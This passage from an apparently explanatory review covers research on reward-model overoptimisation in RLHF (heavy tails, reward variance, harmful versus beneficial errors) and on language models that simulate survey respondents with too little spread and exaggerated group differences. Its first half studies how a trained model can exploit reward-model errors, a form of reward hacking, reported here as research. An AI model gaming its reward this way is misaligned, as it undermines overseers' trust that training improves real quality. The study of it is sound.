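The error's independence from the true reward matters just as much. In one of their examples, the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The highest scores then come almost entirely from answers in that range, so strong optimisation can't push the average true reward above 1.

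Earlier experiments found that training against small reward models eventually lowers the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and quality explains this, since the reward models they measured seemed to have light tails.

### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, a standard measure of how heavy a tail is.

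Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's texts were both roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution but no clear sign of a power law. Llama's texts are the more relevant test because RLHF doesn't start from a model that generates random tokens.

They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. The highest-scoring one received 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama's probability of writing it was about e^(−1,340). A policy that gave this answer 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Best-of-N sampling could choose from more than a million answers with the same divergence.

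These measurements are consistent with light tails but can't establish them. They describe the scores, not the errors, although heavy-tailed errors would usually make the scores heavy-tailed too. The theorem also concerns ever rarer answers, and a sample of 16,000 will probably miss anything that occurs once in 100,000 answers.

Tail estimates can also go wrong in larger samples. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) used toxicity classifiers to estimate the tail index, which is positive for heavy tails, zero for exponential-like tails and negative for tails with an upper limit. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model's input seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 the difference was 0.009.

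One classifier's scores also seemed very heavy-tailed, because they were probabilities and many were bunched just below 1. The indices were 0.9 to 1.2 for text from four language models, but fell to between −0.18 and 0 after Zhou converted the scores to log-odds and used a higher threshold. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues didn't fit a tail curve or check whether the fit was stable across thresholds. The mistake with probabilities gives no particular reason to doubt their finding, though, because it made light tails look heavy.

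*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. Hsu and colleagues' estimates range from light to heavy across 500 prompts, but by "heavy" they mean that many answers score close to a fixed maximum.

Zhang and colleagues created heavy tails artificially to test their effect. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on scores raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the original sign. A stronger reward model provided the true reward. The transformation doesn't change the order of the answers, so it wouldn't affect any test of rank accuracy. With the transformed scores and the usual penalty, true reward rose at first and then collapsed as the model moved away from its starting point.

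True reward was much steadier when they replaced the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence:

D_α(π‖π₀) = [1/(α − 1)] × ln Σ π₀(y) [π(y)/π₀(y)]^α

For α above 1, this penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. In the power-law column of the table above, a Rényi divergence with α = 2 would be 9.2, 11.5 and 13.8 nats, so the penalty would rise as answers became more extreme instead of falling.

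The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the tails. Raising scores to a high power also makes the largest ones bigger relative to the penalty. For α above 1, Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL divergence, so the new penalty was at least as strong as the KL penalty at the same β.

### Comparing whole distributions of rewards

Some developers try to keep the reward model up to date by repeating the process in rounds. In each round, people compare answers from the latest language model, and developers train a new reward model on those comparisons. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a small language model and a very weak penalty, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges.

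Researchers usually track training against a reward model by comparing the model's average score with the average true reward. Wolf and colleagues argue that these averages miss differences among the highest scores, which influence training the most. They therefore used maximum mean discrepancy to compare the distributions of scores and true rewards for answers to 2,000 held-out prompts.

They first rescaled each set of rewards to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change how a reward function ranks language models, so these differences shouldn't count as errors. Suppose that, after rescaling, the true reward is −1 for half the answers and 1 for the other half, while the reward model gives −1/3 to 90% of answers and 3 to the rest. The means and variances are equal, but the discrepancy is about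 0.53 with the Gaussian kernel from the city survey.

The gap between average score and average true reward narrowed with each round. Training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far worked best. In the first round, true reward collapsed once the divergence passed about 200 nats, far beyond what best-of-N could reach, but it did not collapse in later rounds. In every round, though, the discrepancy fell at first and rose again at high divergence, so the reward model still became less reliable as the language model moved further away.

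Maximum mean discrepancy detects more than differences in the average, but it is not very sensitive to the extreme tail. If two distributions differ only in their top 1%, the discrepancy with this kernel can't exceed 0.014. Like the other divergences, it also can't show whether the highest scores went to the best answers.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model that ranks every answer correctly will always pick the best of the N sampled answers in best-of-N, but it can still be a poor training signal in RLHF. Training makes an answer more likely when its score is above the average for that prompt, and the size of the increase depends on how far above average the score is. A reward model that scores three likely answers 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 may rank them perfectly, but training on those scores will hardly change the language model.

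Razin and colleagues measure this separation by reward variance, the variance of the scores across the language model's own answers to a prompt. They prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount, and this bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the bound is ten times larger. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small and prevents it from growing quickly during training.

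Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. The best reward model also depends on the language model being trained, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one language model's likely answers but nearly equal scores to another's.

To test this, they added a sixth reward model to the five described earlier. It ranked all answers exactly as the true reward did but compressed the differences between them. They put all the scores on the same scale and trained Pythia-2.8B with each reward model. The last column ranks the reward models by how much they raised true reward after one pass through the prompts. This order follows from the rank correlations in the paper.

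| Reward model's training pairs | Reward variance | Accuracy, Pythia's answers | Accuracy, UltraFeedback | Rank by gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from Pythia | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% from Pythia | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% from Pythia | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% from Pythia | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| None from Pythia | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
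| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

Reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.28 on Pythia's answers and −0.51 on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

Six reward models are too few for firm conclusions, and the artificial one strongly affects the correlations for accuracy. The other five rank in the same order by variance and accuracy on Pythia's answers, so only the artificial model separates the two explanations. That model does show clearly that perfect accuracy isn't enough.

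For the first couple of passes, training on some of the less accurate reward models worked better than training on the true reward, which had a variance of only 0.256. With longer training, the gains from the imperfect reward models levelled off sooner, and true reward sometimes fell.

High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the model with the highest variance was inaccurate. It produced the largest rise in its own score, without a matching rise in true reward.

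### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Accuracy also counts all ranking errors equally, although some do more damage in training than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified language model in which each answer has its own adjustable log-weight. Training changes that log-weight at the rate

π(y) × [r(y) − average reward]

An answer therefore gains weight fastest if it is both likely and better than average. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is then −0.638, and the mediocre answer's log-weight grows about 175 times as fast as the best answer's. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stay stuck near such a mediocre answer arbitrarily long.

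This leads them to divide errors into three kinds:

- **Harmful:** the reward model gives a bad answer a high score. A middling score can also do harm if the bad answer is likely, because training may stall there.
- **Benign:** the answer's wrong score is still below the average, or the answer is so unlikely that it hardly affects training.
- **Beneficial:** the reward model underrates a mediocre but likely answer, which steers training towards better ones.

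Shang and colleagues' claim that errors on unlikely answers are benign rests on different assumptions from the heavy-tail theorem, so the two do not necessarily contradict each other. Shang and colleagues assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that training has a fixed length. Their guarantee holds only for answers below a certain probability, and that threshold shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

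Researchers tested the effect of rewarding mediocre answers by training Qwen3-1.7B to write responses that met two constraints at once. One such constraint was starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start of training, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. In that case, rewarding only responses that met both constraints could teach the model both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both reward methods tended to work.

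The same analysis gives a new measure, harm-aware accuracy. It counts a pair as correct if

r(rejected answer) < max{r(preferred answer), average score of the language model's own answers}

Suppose the average score is 0.5, the preferred answer scores 0.1 and the rejected one scores 0.3. This is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because training won't usually favour an answer with a below-average score. If the rejected answer scored 0.7, it would be an error under both measures. Harm-aware accuracy can be too lenient, since a reward model that scores the best possible answer below average may prevent the language model from learning it.

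Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by its harm-aware accuracy usually missed out on less of the possible gain. But the rank correlations were all below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant. Giving more weight to pairs that the language model was likely to write didn't consistently help.

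### Whether the worst slice predicts training results

On a translation benchmark that Gehrmann discusses, the tested reward models were nearly perfect on easy pairs, but the two best models scored between 61% and 80% on hard pairs, depending on the language and direction. Nobody in that comparison trained a language model with the scores, so it doesn't show that the hard pairs are a better guide to training.

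The results of Razin and colleagues allow a small test with two slices, Pythia's answers and the UltraFeedback pairs. Across the five ordinary reward models, the lower of the two accuracies has a rank correlation of 0.9 with the gain in true reward. The correlation is 0.7 for the average of the two accuracies and −0.3 for UltraFeedback accuracy alone.

Worst-slice accuracy outperforms average accuracy as a predictor mainly because of the reward model trained only on Pythia's answers. That model finished third of the five, matching its rank by worst-slice accuracy, but it ranks last by average accuracy. One reward model is weak evidence for a general rule. Including the artificial reward model lowers the correlations to 0.37 for the worst slice and 0.20 for the average, because it is perfectly accurate on both slices and neither score measures how little it separates likely answers.

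## Simulated respondents who agree too much

Many of the language models used to simulate survey respondents have had this kind of training, and their answers often vary less than people's do. This variance compression may not show up at all in a score based only on averages.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets into a benchmark for predicting how groups of people answer. The datasets include opinion surveys, personality tests, moral dilemmas, gambles and ratings of jokes. Each test case gives the model a multiple-choice question and a description of a group, such as online workers in the United States. The model predicts the share of the group that chose each option. The score compares the model's total variation distance from the human answers with that of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability:

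S = 100 × [1 − TV(human, model) / TV(human, uniform)]

If people split 70/30, a uniform guess is off by 0.20. A model that predicts 80/20 is off by 0.10 and scores 50, while one that predicts 95/5 is off by 0.25 and scores −25.

The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Its average distance from the human answers was 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a uniform guess. Ten models scored below zero. Larger models generally did better. Scores for the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.1 rose from −0.2 at 8 billion parameters to 28.4 at 405 billion. The best models reached about 60 on US opinion surveys, but they often did worse than a uniform guess at predicting Machiavellian attitudes, belief in conspiracy theories and how funny people find jokes.

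A perfect model would not score 100 either, because of sampling noise in the human answers. The dataset of gambles has about 17 human answers per question. When a question divides people evenly, a sample of 17 differs from the true shares by 0.10 on average. A uniform guess is off by an average of 0.335 over the broad populations in the benchmark. If it were off by the same amount on these evenly divided questions, a perfect model would score about 70 on them.

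All 45 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the score of 40.8 is weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026. Newer benchmarks use different tasks and scales, so their scores can't be compared with 40.8. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) tests predictions of long records of people's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest among the models, with 44.55, but people who saw the same records did considerably better. *BehaviorBench* (2026) ranks models separately on predicting individuals and on predicting distributions. Both rankings use the share of other models that each model beats, so a model could come first in either one and still be far from the human answers.

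Hu and colleagues also tested narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49, on questions where groups differed most. On the same questions, all five models they examined scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower for specific groups than for the general population. The drop was largest for groups defined by religious practice (9.9 points), followed by political affiliation or ideology (5.0), and smallest for age (1.5) and gender (1.2). Choosing questions with large group differences probably made these drops larger than usual. The human shares for each group also come from fewer people, and the extra noise may explain part of the smallest drops.

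### Questions that divide people

Hu and colleagues sorted the questions by the entropy of the human answers, divided by its maximum, to see how disagreement affects the score. On this scale, 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means all the options are equally popular. They then compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers had trained further to follow instructions, often using human preferences.

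Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on the questions where people agreed most. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8 (a 76/24 split on a yes-or-no question) and became a loss on the most divided questions. The correlation between entropy and gain was −0.94, but it was calculated from averages over bins of questions, so individual questions may differ a lot from the pattern.

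The scoring may exaggerate this reversal. The formula above breaks down when people split evenly, because the uniform guess is then right and the denominator is zero. The benchmark therefore divides by the uniform guess's average distance over the whole dataset. If that average is 0.20, a uniform guess scores 100 on a 50/50 question and −125 on a 95/5 question. Any model with flat predictions will score well on divided questions and badly on the others, even if it has learned nothing about people's opinions. Several base models were barely better than a uniform guess overall (the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 1.2), so their advantage on divided questions may come partly from flat predictions rather than from having learned how opinions vary. Comparing each model with a uniform guess at every level of disagreement would help separate these two explanations.

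Hu and colleagues also used different methods to get predictions from base and tuned models. They read off the probability that base models gave each option's letter, but asked tuned models to state percentages, which works much better for tuned models. The measured gain therefore combines the effects of tuning and the change in method.

### Why tuning might narrow the answers

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by the two directions of Kullback-Leibler divergence. A base model learns by minimising log loss, and therefore the human-to-model divergence, which heavily penalises missing answers. Training against a reward model with a penalty, as in the previous section, minimises a divergence in the other direction. The best possible result of that training was π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)e^(U(y)/β), and for any other model π,

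KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖π₀) − E_π[U]/β + constant

Multiplying the divergence from the model to π* by −β gives the training objective, apart from a constant, so maximising the objective minimises the divergence. Divergence in this direction penalises the model only lightly for missing answers that π* includes.

The difference matters when a model can't match its target exactly. Suppose 45% of people answer 1 on a five-point scale, 45% answer 5, and the remaining 10% are spread evenly over 2, 3 and 4. One model assigns 20% to every answer, while another assigns 90% to answer 1 and 2.5% to each of the others.

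| Model | Human to model (nats) | Model to human (nats) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for every answer | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 90% for answer 1 | 1.02 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

The flat model scores better in the human-to-model direction, while the model that nearly leaves out half the population scores better in the other direction. The second model also scores slightly better on total variation, the basis of the SimBench score.

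This explanation is incomplete, though, because a model flexible enough to match its target would do so under either direction. The target of preference tuning is itself narrower than human opinion. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, and the base model also gives A 70% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The ideal trained model then gives A 84% of the time with β = 1, and 99.99% of the time with β = 0.1. So even perfect training would produce too much agreement, and we can't tell from the SimBench results how much of the narrowing comes from each cause.

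Hu and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much tuning lowered scores by narrowing the model's predictions. This method splits an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, here the entropy of the model's prediction, and a part that doesn't. In one regression, tuning lowered entropy by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, each additional unit of entropy was associated with a score 15.6 points higher, after controlling for tuning, human disagreement, the dataset and the model family. Multiplying the two unrounded estimates gives an indirect effect of −1.74 points. The direct effect was +6.46 points, for a total of +4.72.

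The direct effect includes every effect of tuning except the change in entropy, so it also includes the switch to stated percentages. Hu and colleagues suggest that better instruction-following explains most of it, but the analysis can't confirm this. The regression also assumes that extra entropy helps equally on every question. But a more confident prediction should help where people agree and hurt where they don't, so an average of −1.74 could hide a larger loss on divided questions.

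### Centre, spread and shape

The distribution of a model's answers can have the wrong average, spread or shape. The item-mean study by Ahn and colleagues, the source of the median standard-deviation ratio of 0.63 mentioned earlier, measured all three in four datasets. These are SocSci210, a collection of social science experiments; Twin-2K-500, a long survey of about 2,000 Americans; the Megastudy, a set of later studies with people from the same pool; and ANES, a US election survey. The last three columns split the squared 2-Wasserstein distance for each question into terms for average, spread and shape. Each value is a median over questions, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

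| Dataset | Standard deviation, model ÷ human | Questions with narrower model answers | Location | Spread | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocSci210 | 0.49 | 92% | 22% | 37% | 29% |
| Megastudy | 0.63 | 95% | 17% | 36% | 33% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 0.58 | 84% | 37% | 26% | 32% |
| ANES | 0.99 | 50% | 40% | 4% | 60% |

The ANES results come from only four questions, and the 95% interval for the shape term runs from 32% to 89%. ANES also had the smallest overall distance from the human answers, so a large share there doesn't mean an unusually large error. Its predictions came from GPT-3, which OpenAI released before developers routinely tuned chatbots on human preferences. The nearly correct spread would fit the idea that such tuning causes compression, but four questions are too few to test it.

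The model's answers could have the right shape but be too narrow. To test this, Ahn and colleagues shifted and narrowed the human answers to each question to match the model's mean and standard deviation. They then rounded the results to the nearest option and moved any that fell off the scale back to its nearest end.

In the city survey, Group B's answers have a mean of 1.88 and a standard deviation of 1.09. If a model shifted and compressed these answers to a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6, answers of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 would become 2.0, 2.6, 3.1, 3.7 and 4.2. After rounding, 50% of the group would answer 2, 40% would answer 3 and 10% would answer 4. The distribution would be narrower and higher on the scale, but most answers would still cluster at its lower end.

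The researchers measured this lopsidedness by skewness, which is positive when most answers are low and a few are much higher. Shifting and narrowing don't change skewness, though rounding can. The researchers then calculated how well the skewness of each set of answers correlated across questions with that of the original human answers.

| Dataset | Questions | Compressed human answers | Model answers |
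|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | 130 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 37 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| SocSci210 | 496 | 0.63 | −0.03 |

In SocSci210, the model's answers were unrelated to the direction in which human answers leaned. This suggests that compression is not the only problem, because compression alone should leave the two columns similar.

A researcher who knew the human mean and standard deviation could shift and stretch the model's answers linearly to match them. This would remove the location and spread terms but increase the shape term, 2σ_pσ_q(1 − ρ), because stretching raises the model's standard deviation σ_q. If σ_q started at 0.63 times the human standard deviation, the shape term would become about 1.6 times as large. In the Megastudy, the correction would therefore leave roughly half of the original squared distance, rather than the third one might expect from the table.

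### How much narrowness to expect

A model that predicts individuals should compress the spread of answers somewhat. When people in Twin-2K-500 answered the same questions again about four weeks later, many gave different answers. Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61% of the variance around each question's average is stable and the rest is noise. A model that perfectly predicted the stable part of every person's answer would have a standard-deviation ratio of about √0.61, or 0.78, well above the actual ratio of 0.58.

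The temperature setting probably contributed too. The predictions in the three datasets with narrow answers all came from models at temperature zero, where a model always returns its most likely answer. If a model gives a certain kind of person a 70% chance of answering yes, it will answer yes for every such person. These ratios therefore reflect both the model and the temperature setting.

Accuracy on individual answers doesn't reveal that simulated respondents agree too much, and excessive agreement can even raise the score. Ahn and colleagues built a baseline that ignores all information about a person and predicts the average answer that other people gave to the question, so its simulated population is almost unanimous. On a scale where 100 means exact agreement, the baseline beat the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. In Twin-2K-500, it reached 92.6% of the accuracy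 with which people reproduced their own earlier answers, compared with 89.0% for the language model. The baseline had the advantage of other people's answers to the same question, but its result shows that a high accuracy score requires little variety.

Training on human answers can restore the spread of a model's answers while making them less accurate in other ways. In the Megastudy, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the median standard-deviation ratio from 0.63 to 0.93, which would look like a great improvement to an evaluator who checked nothing else. But the correlation between the model's and people's average answers fell from 0.78 to 0.59, and the typical gap between those averages grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. The fine-tuned model was also worse at predicting how a person's answers to particular questions departed from the average.

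### Buying instant noodles

Surveys often offer only a few options, but *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a quantity that can take many values, the number of packs of instant noodles a shopper would buy. The data came from an unpublished 2010 experiment in Korea, so the models are unlikely to have seen it in training. The 52 participants, all in their twenties, imagined shopping under 12 promotions, such as a coupon or a free gift with one of three brands. For each promotion, they reported whether they would buy noodles, which brand and how many packs.

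Ten language models answered the same questions for matching profiles. Moon and colleagues compared them with simple baselines made from the human data. For every promotion, the pooled baseline predicts the distribution of human answers across all 12 promotions. Another baseline uses the average quantity for each promotion and predicts that everyone buys exactly that amount. The table shows the quantity results, in packs, for both baselines and four of the models.

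| Prediction | Error in the mean | 1-Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled human answers | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.73 | 1.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.90 | 1.97 |
| Everyone buys the human average | 0 | 2.67 |
| LLaVA-Next 8B | 2.95 | 3.16 |

No model beat the pooled baseline, and the best model was more than twice as far from the human answers as that baseline was. Two models, LLaVA-Next 8B and GPT-4.1-nano, did worse than assuming that everyone buys the average, although the paper's text places all ten models between the two baselines.

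Moon and colleagues conclude that models adjust their averages to the promotion but lose the human spread, which makes evaluation by averages misleading. Qwen3-VL-8B fits this description because it had the smallest error in the mean of any model but only the fourth-smallest 1-Wasserstein distance. For Gemini and GPT-5.2, the wrong average seems to be the main problem, because the distance can never be smaller than the difference between the two means and is only slightly larger for these models. This comparison is approximate. Llama 3.2 11B's reported error in the mean is larger than its distance, which is impossible for a single set of answers, so the two columns probably average over different sets. No model beat the pooled baseline on the mean either.

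The baseline was hard to beat because it used answers from the same people the models were imitating, and the promotions it ignored changed their behaviour only modestly. Its errors would be larger in a setting where conditions mattered more. The result still matters to a company that already has some sales data, because having information about the promotions did not make up for the models' other errors.

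Five of the ten models beat the pooled baseline at predicting brand choice. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.014, against 0.074 for the baseline. However, the prompts listed each person's preferences among the three brands, such as 50%, 30% and 20%, so much of the variety in the models' answers came from the human data.

A unanimous simulation can score well on the yes-or-no question of whether to buy at all. The respondents simulated by four models all bought noodles under every promotion. Since about 95% of real people did too, these models were off by less than 5 percentage points on average, but their log loss would have been infinite because they gave zero probability to not buying, which some people chose.

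### Experiments that replicate with the wrong spread

Scientists often judge a simulated experiment by whether it reproduces the original effect. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave 11 language models the tasks from nine published experiments in operations management, the study of decisions about stock, prices and supply chains. They counted an experiment as replicated if the effect went in the original direction with a p-value below 0.01. They also measured the Wasserstein distance between the models' decisions and those of people in a recent replication project.

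The strongest models replicated most of the nine experiments, and Qwen 2.5 72B replicated seven. Yet every model's distribution of decisions differed substantially from the human one. Zhang and colleagues examined the causes only for Llama 3.3 70B. Differences in spread accounted for over 70% of its distance from the human distribution in four experiments, which involved ordering along a supply chain, setting minimum prices in auctions, forecasting demand and choosing how much stock to hold. Differences in the mean mattered more in two experiments, and the other three were mixed. The analysis compared only means and standard deviations, so it didn't measure differences in shape separately. In the stock experiment, people's orders covered a wide range, while those of four strong models clustered on a few values.

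A replicated effect can also have the wrong size. In the forecasting experiment, participants predicted the next day's demand from past data. The key measure was how far they moved their forecast towards the latest figure, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely.

| Market | Best response | People | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
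| Unstable | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

In the experiment, people overreacted in the stable market and underreacted in the unstable one. All 11 models did the same, so all of them count as replicating it. But in the unstable market, people were only slightly below the best response, while GPT-4 was far below it.

Too little spread also makes replication easier. The t-statistic for a difference between two averages is proportional to the difference divided by the standard deviation, so halving the standard deviation doubles the t-statistic for the same difference. The researchers used a significance threshold of 0.01, stricter than the human replication project's 0.05, which raises the t-statistic needed in a large sample from 1.96 to 2.58. The stricter threshold offsets the advantage only if the simulated standard deviation is at least 76% of the human one.

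### Asking for one answer or a distribution

A researcher can simulate a population by asking a model for one answer many times, or by asking it once for the percentage of people who would give each answer. Hu and colleagues compared stated percentages with the probabilities that tuned models assigned to each option's letter. Stated percentages scored better for every tuned model they tested, and letter probabilities often scored far below zero, the score of a uniform guess. For example, if people split 60/40 on a question, a model that puts 99% on the majority answer is off by 39 percentage points, while a uniform guess is off by 10.

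This is probably because tuning teaches a model to give the best reply. If a researcher asks for one person's opinion, the best reply is the most common opinion, however many times the question is repeated. If the researcher asks for percentages, the best reply is an accurate description of the disagreement. Asking for percentages also avoids the distortion caused by a low sampling temperature. A model that assigns a probability of 60% to yes and 40% to no will say yes 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and every time at zero, but it can state the 60% and 40% at any temperature.

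Stated percentages also have limits. The SimBench prompt asks for whole numbers, so if one person in 1,000 gives an answer, a model has to report it as either 0% or 1%. Percentages for separate questions also don't show which answers the same person gives, and they can't replace participants who respond to each other over many rounds. For those uses, researchers still need individual simulated answers.

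Raising the temperature makes individual answers more varied, and Zhang and colleagues found that tuning it along with other sampling settings fairly consistently brought simulated decisions closer to human ones. In some cases, open models with good settings matched or beat larger commercial models with default settings. But raising the temperature doesn't tell a model which answers people give, and in some experiments it produced extreme decisions.

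Asking a model to reason before answering is less reliable. On SimBench, it lowered GPT-4.1's score from 34.6 to 33.1 and hardly changed DeepSeek-V3's. In the noodle experiment, average Jensen-Shannon divergence rose from 0.264 with no reasoning to 0.290 with a structured explanation. Moon and colleagues suggest that writing out a justification commits the model to one answer.

In the operations experiments, reasoning often reduced the distance from human decisions, mainly by moving the average. One experiment compared stock orders under two payment schemes. With reasoning, Llama's average order rose from 9.2 to 10.0 units under one scheme and from 7.9 to 9.5 under the other, bringing both closer to the human averages. But the difference between the schemes, which the experiment was designed to measure, shrank from 1.3 units to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also found that when a model wrote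 reasons for repeating the same decision in every round, its decisions tended to be further from the human distribution.

### When the mean is enough

Ahn and colleagues argue that the necessary check depends on the claim. A study that estimates a population's average answer needs only accurate averages, but one that estimates the frequency of different answers must also get the spread and shape of the distribution right.

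The average is enough whenever the result depends only on the total. Suppose half of a shop's customers want one pack of noodles and half want five, while a model predicts three packs for everyone. For 100 customers, the predicted and actual demand are both 300 packs, so the model's error doesn't affect how much the shop should order. But if the shop limits each customer to three packs, the model still predicts sales of 300, while customers buy only 200.

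Simulated answers that vary too little can also lead researchers to plan studies that are too small. The number of participants needed to detect a given difference is proportional to the variance of the answers. With a standard-deviation ratio of 0.63, the simulated variance is about 40% of the human variance. A researcher who used the simulation to choose a sample size would therefore recruit only about 40% of the people needed, even if the model had predicted every average correctly.

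## Simulated surveys that match the population and distort its groups

A simulated population can have nearly the right share of each answer and still assign those answers to the wrong people. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng looked for this problem using ten questions on social attitudes from the US General Social Survey, asked between 2016 and 2024, and 16 questions on values from the World Values Survey, asked in 63 countries.

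Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B each simulated about 100 real respondents per question. The prompt listed a respondent's demographic details, which for the US survey included political views and party. It asked for either a single answer or the probability of every option.

Chen and colleagues also built four predictors from human data alone, fitting them on half the respondents and testing them on people from the other half. The simplest predicts the most common answer to the question for everyone. A demographic lookup uses the answers of people with the same education, race, sex and political views, or of a broader group if there are fewer than 20 such people. The other two are a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

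The table shows results for the US survey when the prompt asked for probabilities. The lookup's log loss was 0.81 (0.80 on the cases that Llama 8B answered). The last column shows the median amount by which eta-squared, the share of variation that group membership explains, exceeded the human value.

| Model | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Log loss | Median excess eta-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.011 | 0.84 | +0.059 |
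| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.017 | 0.84 | +0.104 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.016 | 0.86 | +0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 1.03 | +0.026 |

The paper calls divergences of 0.011 to 0.023 "essentially the human distribution", which is a little generous. On the paper's scale from 0 to 1, a divergence of 0.011 is about the error of estimating that 62% of people choose an answer when half do. Still, these divergences are far better than the 0.056 to 0.090 that the models scored when asked for single answers.

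The divergence is calculated from pooled answers, so it can't measure how strongly a model's answers depend on the simulated respondent's identity. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in a model's answers. For views on traditional gender roles, the figures are about 10% for people and 60% to 69% for the models.

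These are extreme cases. Across all pairs of a question and a demographic trait, the median excess on the US survey was between 0.026 and 0.104, or roughly 3 to 10 percentage points. On the values survey it was between 0.030 and 0.136, excluding Llama 8B's probabilities because 85% of them were unusable. The US medians come from only three questions, on happiness, gender roles and banks, because eta-squared needs numeric answers.

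### Wide gaps and narrow groups

Eta-squared rises if the groups' averages move apart, and also if people within each group become more alike. Suppose two groups of equal size answer a question on a five-point scale:

| | Group averages | Standard deviation within groups | Standard deviation overall | Eta-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.8 and 3.2 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 3% |
| Model with narrower groups | 2.8 and 3.2 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 14% |
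| Model with a wider gap | 2.2 and 3.8 | 1.20 | 1.44 | 31% |
| Model with both | 2.2 and 3.8 | 0.92 | 1.22 | 43% |

The last model has the right pooled mean and variance because the wider gap between groups makes up for the narrower spread within them, so an evaluator who checked only those two figures would find nothing wrong. If a model instead shrank all differences between and within groups by the same proportion, eta-squared would not change.

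For confidence in banks, a rise from 1.5% to 67% means that the gaps between groups grew about 11.5 times relative to the spread within groups. Gaps three times too wide would produce this rise if the standard deviation within groups also fell to about a quarter of its real value.

### What the log loss suggests

Someone who saw only the log losses would conclude that Haiku and Sonnet were equally good and almost as good as the lookup, which beat them by just 0.03 nats. They would also choose either model over Llama 8B. But Sonnet's median excess in eta-squared was almost twice Haiku's, and Llama 8B, with by far the worst loss, had the smallest excess. (Llama 8B's figure is shaky, since 57% of its outputs on this task were invalid.)

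Exaggerated group differences add little to log loss when the real differences are small. Suppose 45% of one group and 55% of another, equally large group say yes, but a model predicts 35% and 65%. The model triples the gap and raises eta-squared from 1% to 9%, yet its excess loss is only 0.02 nats and its pooled share of yes answers is exactly right.

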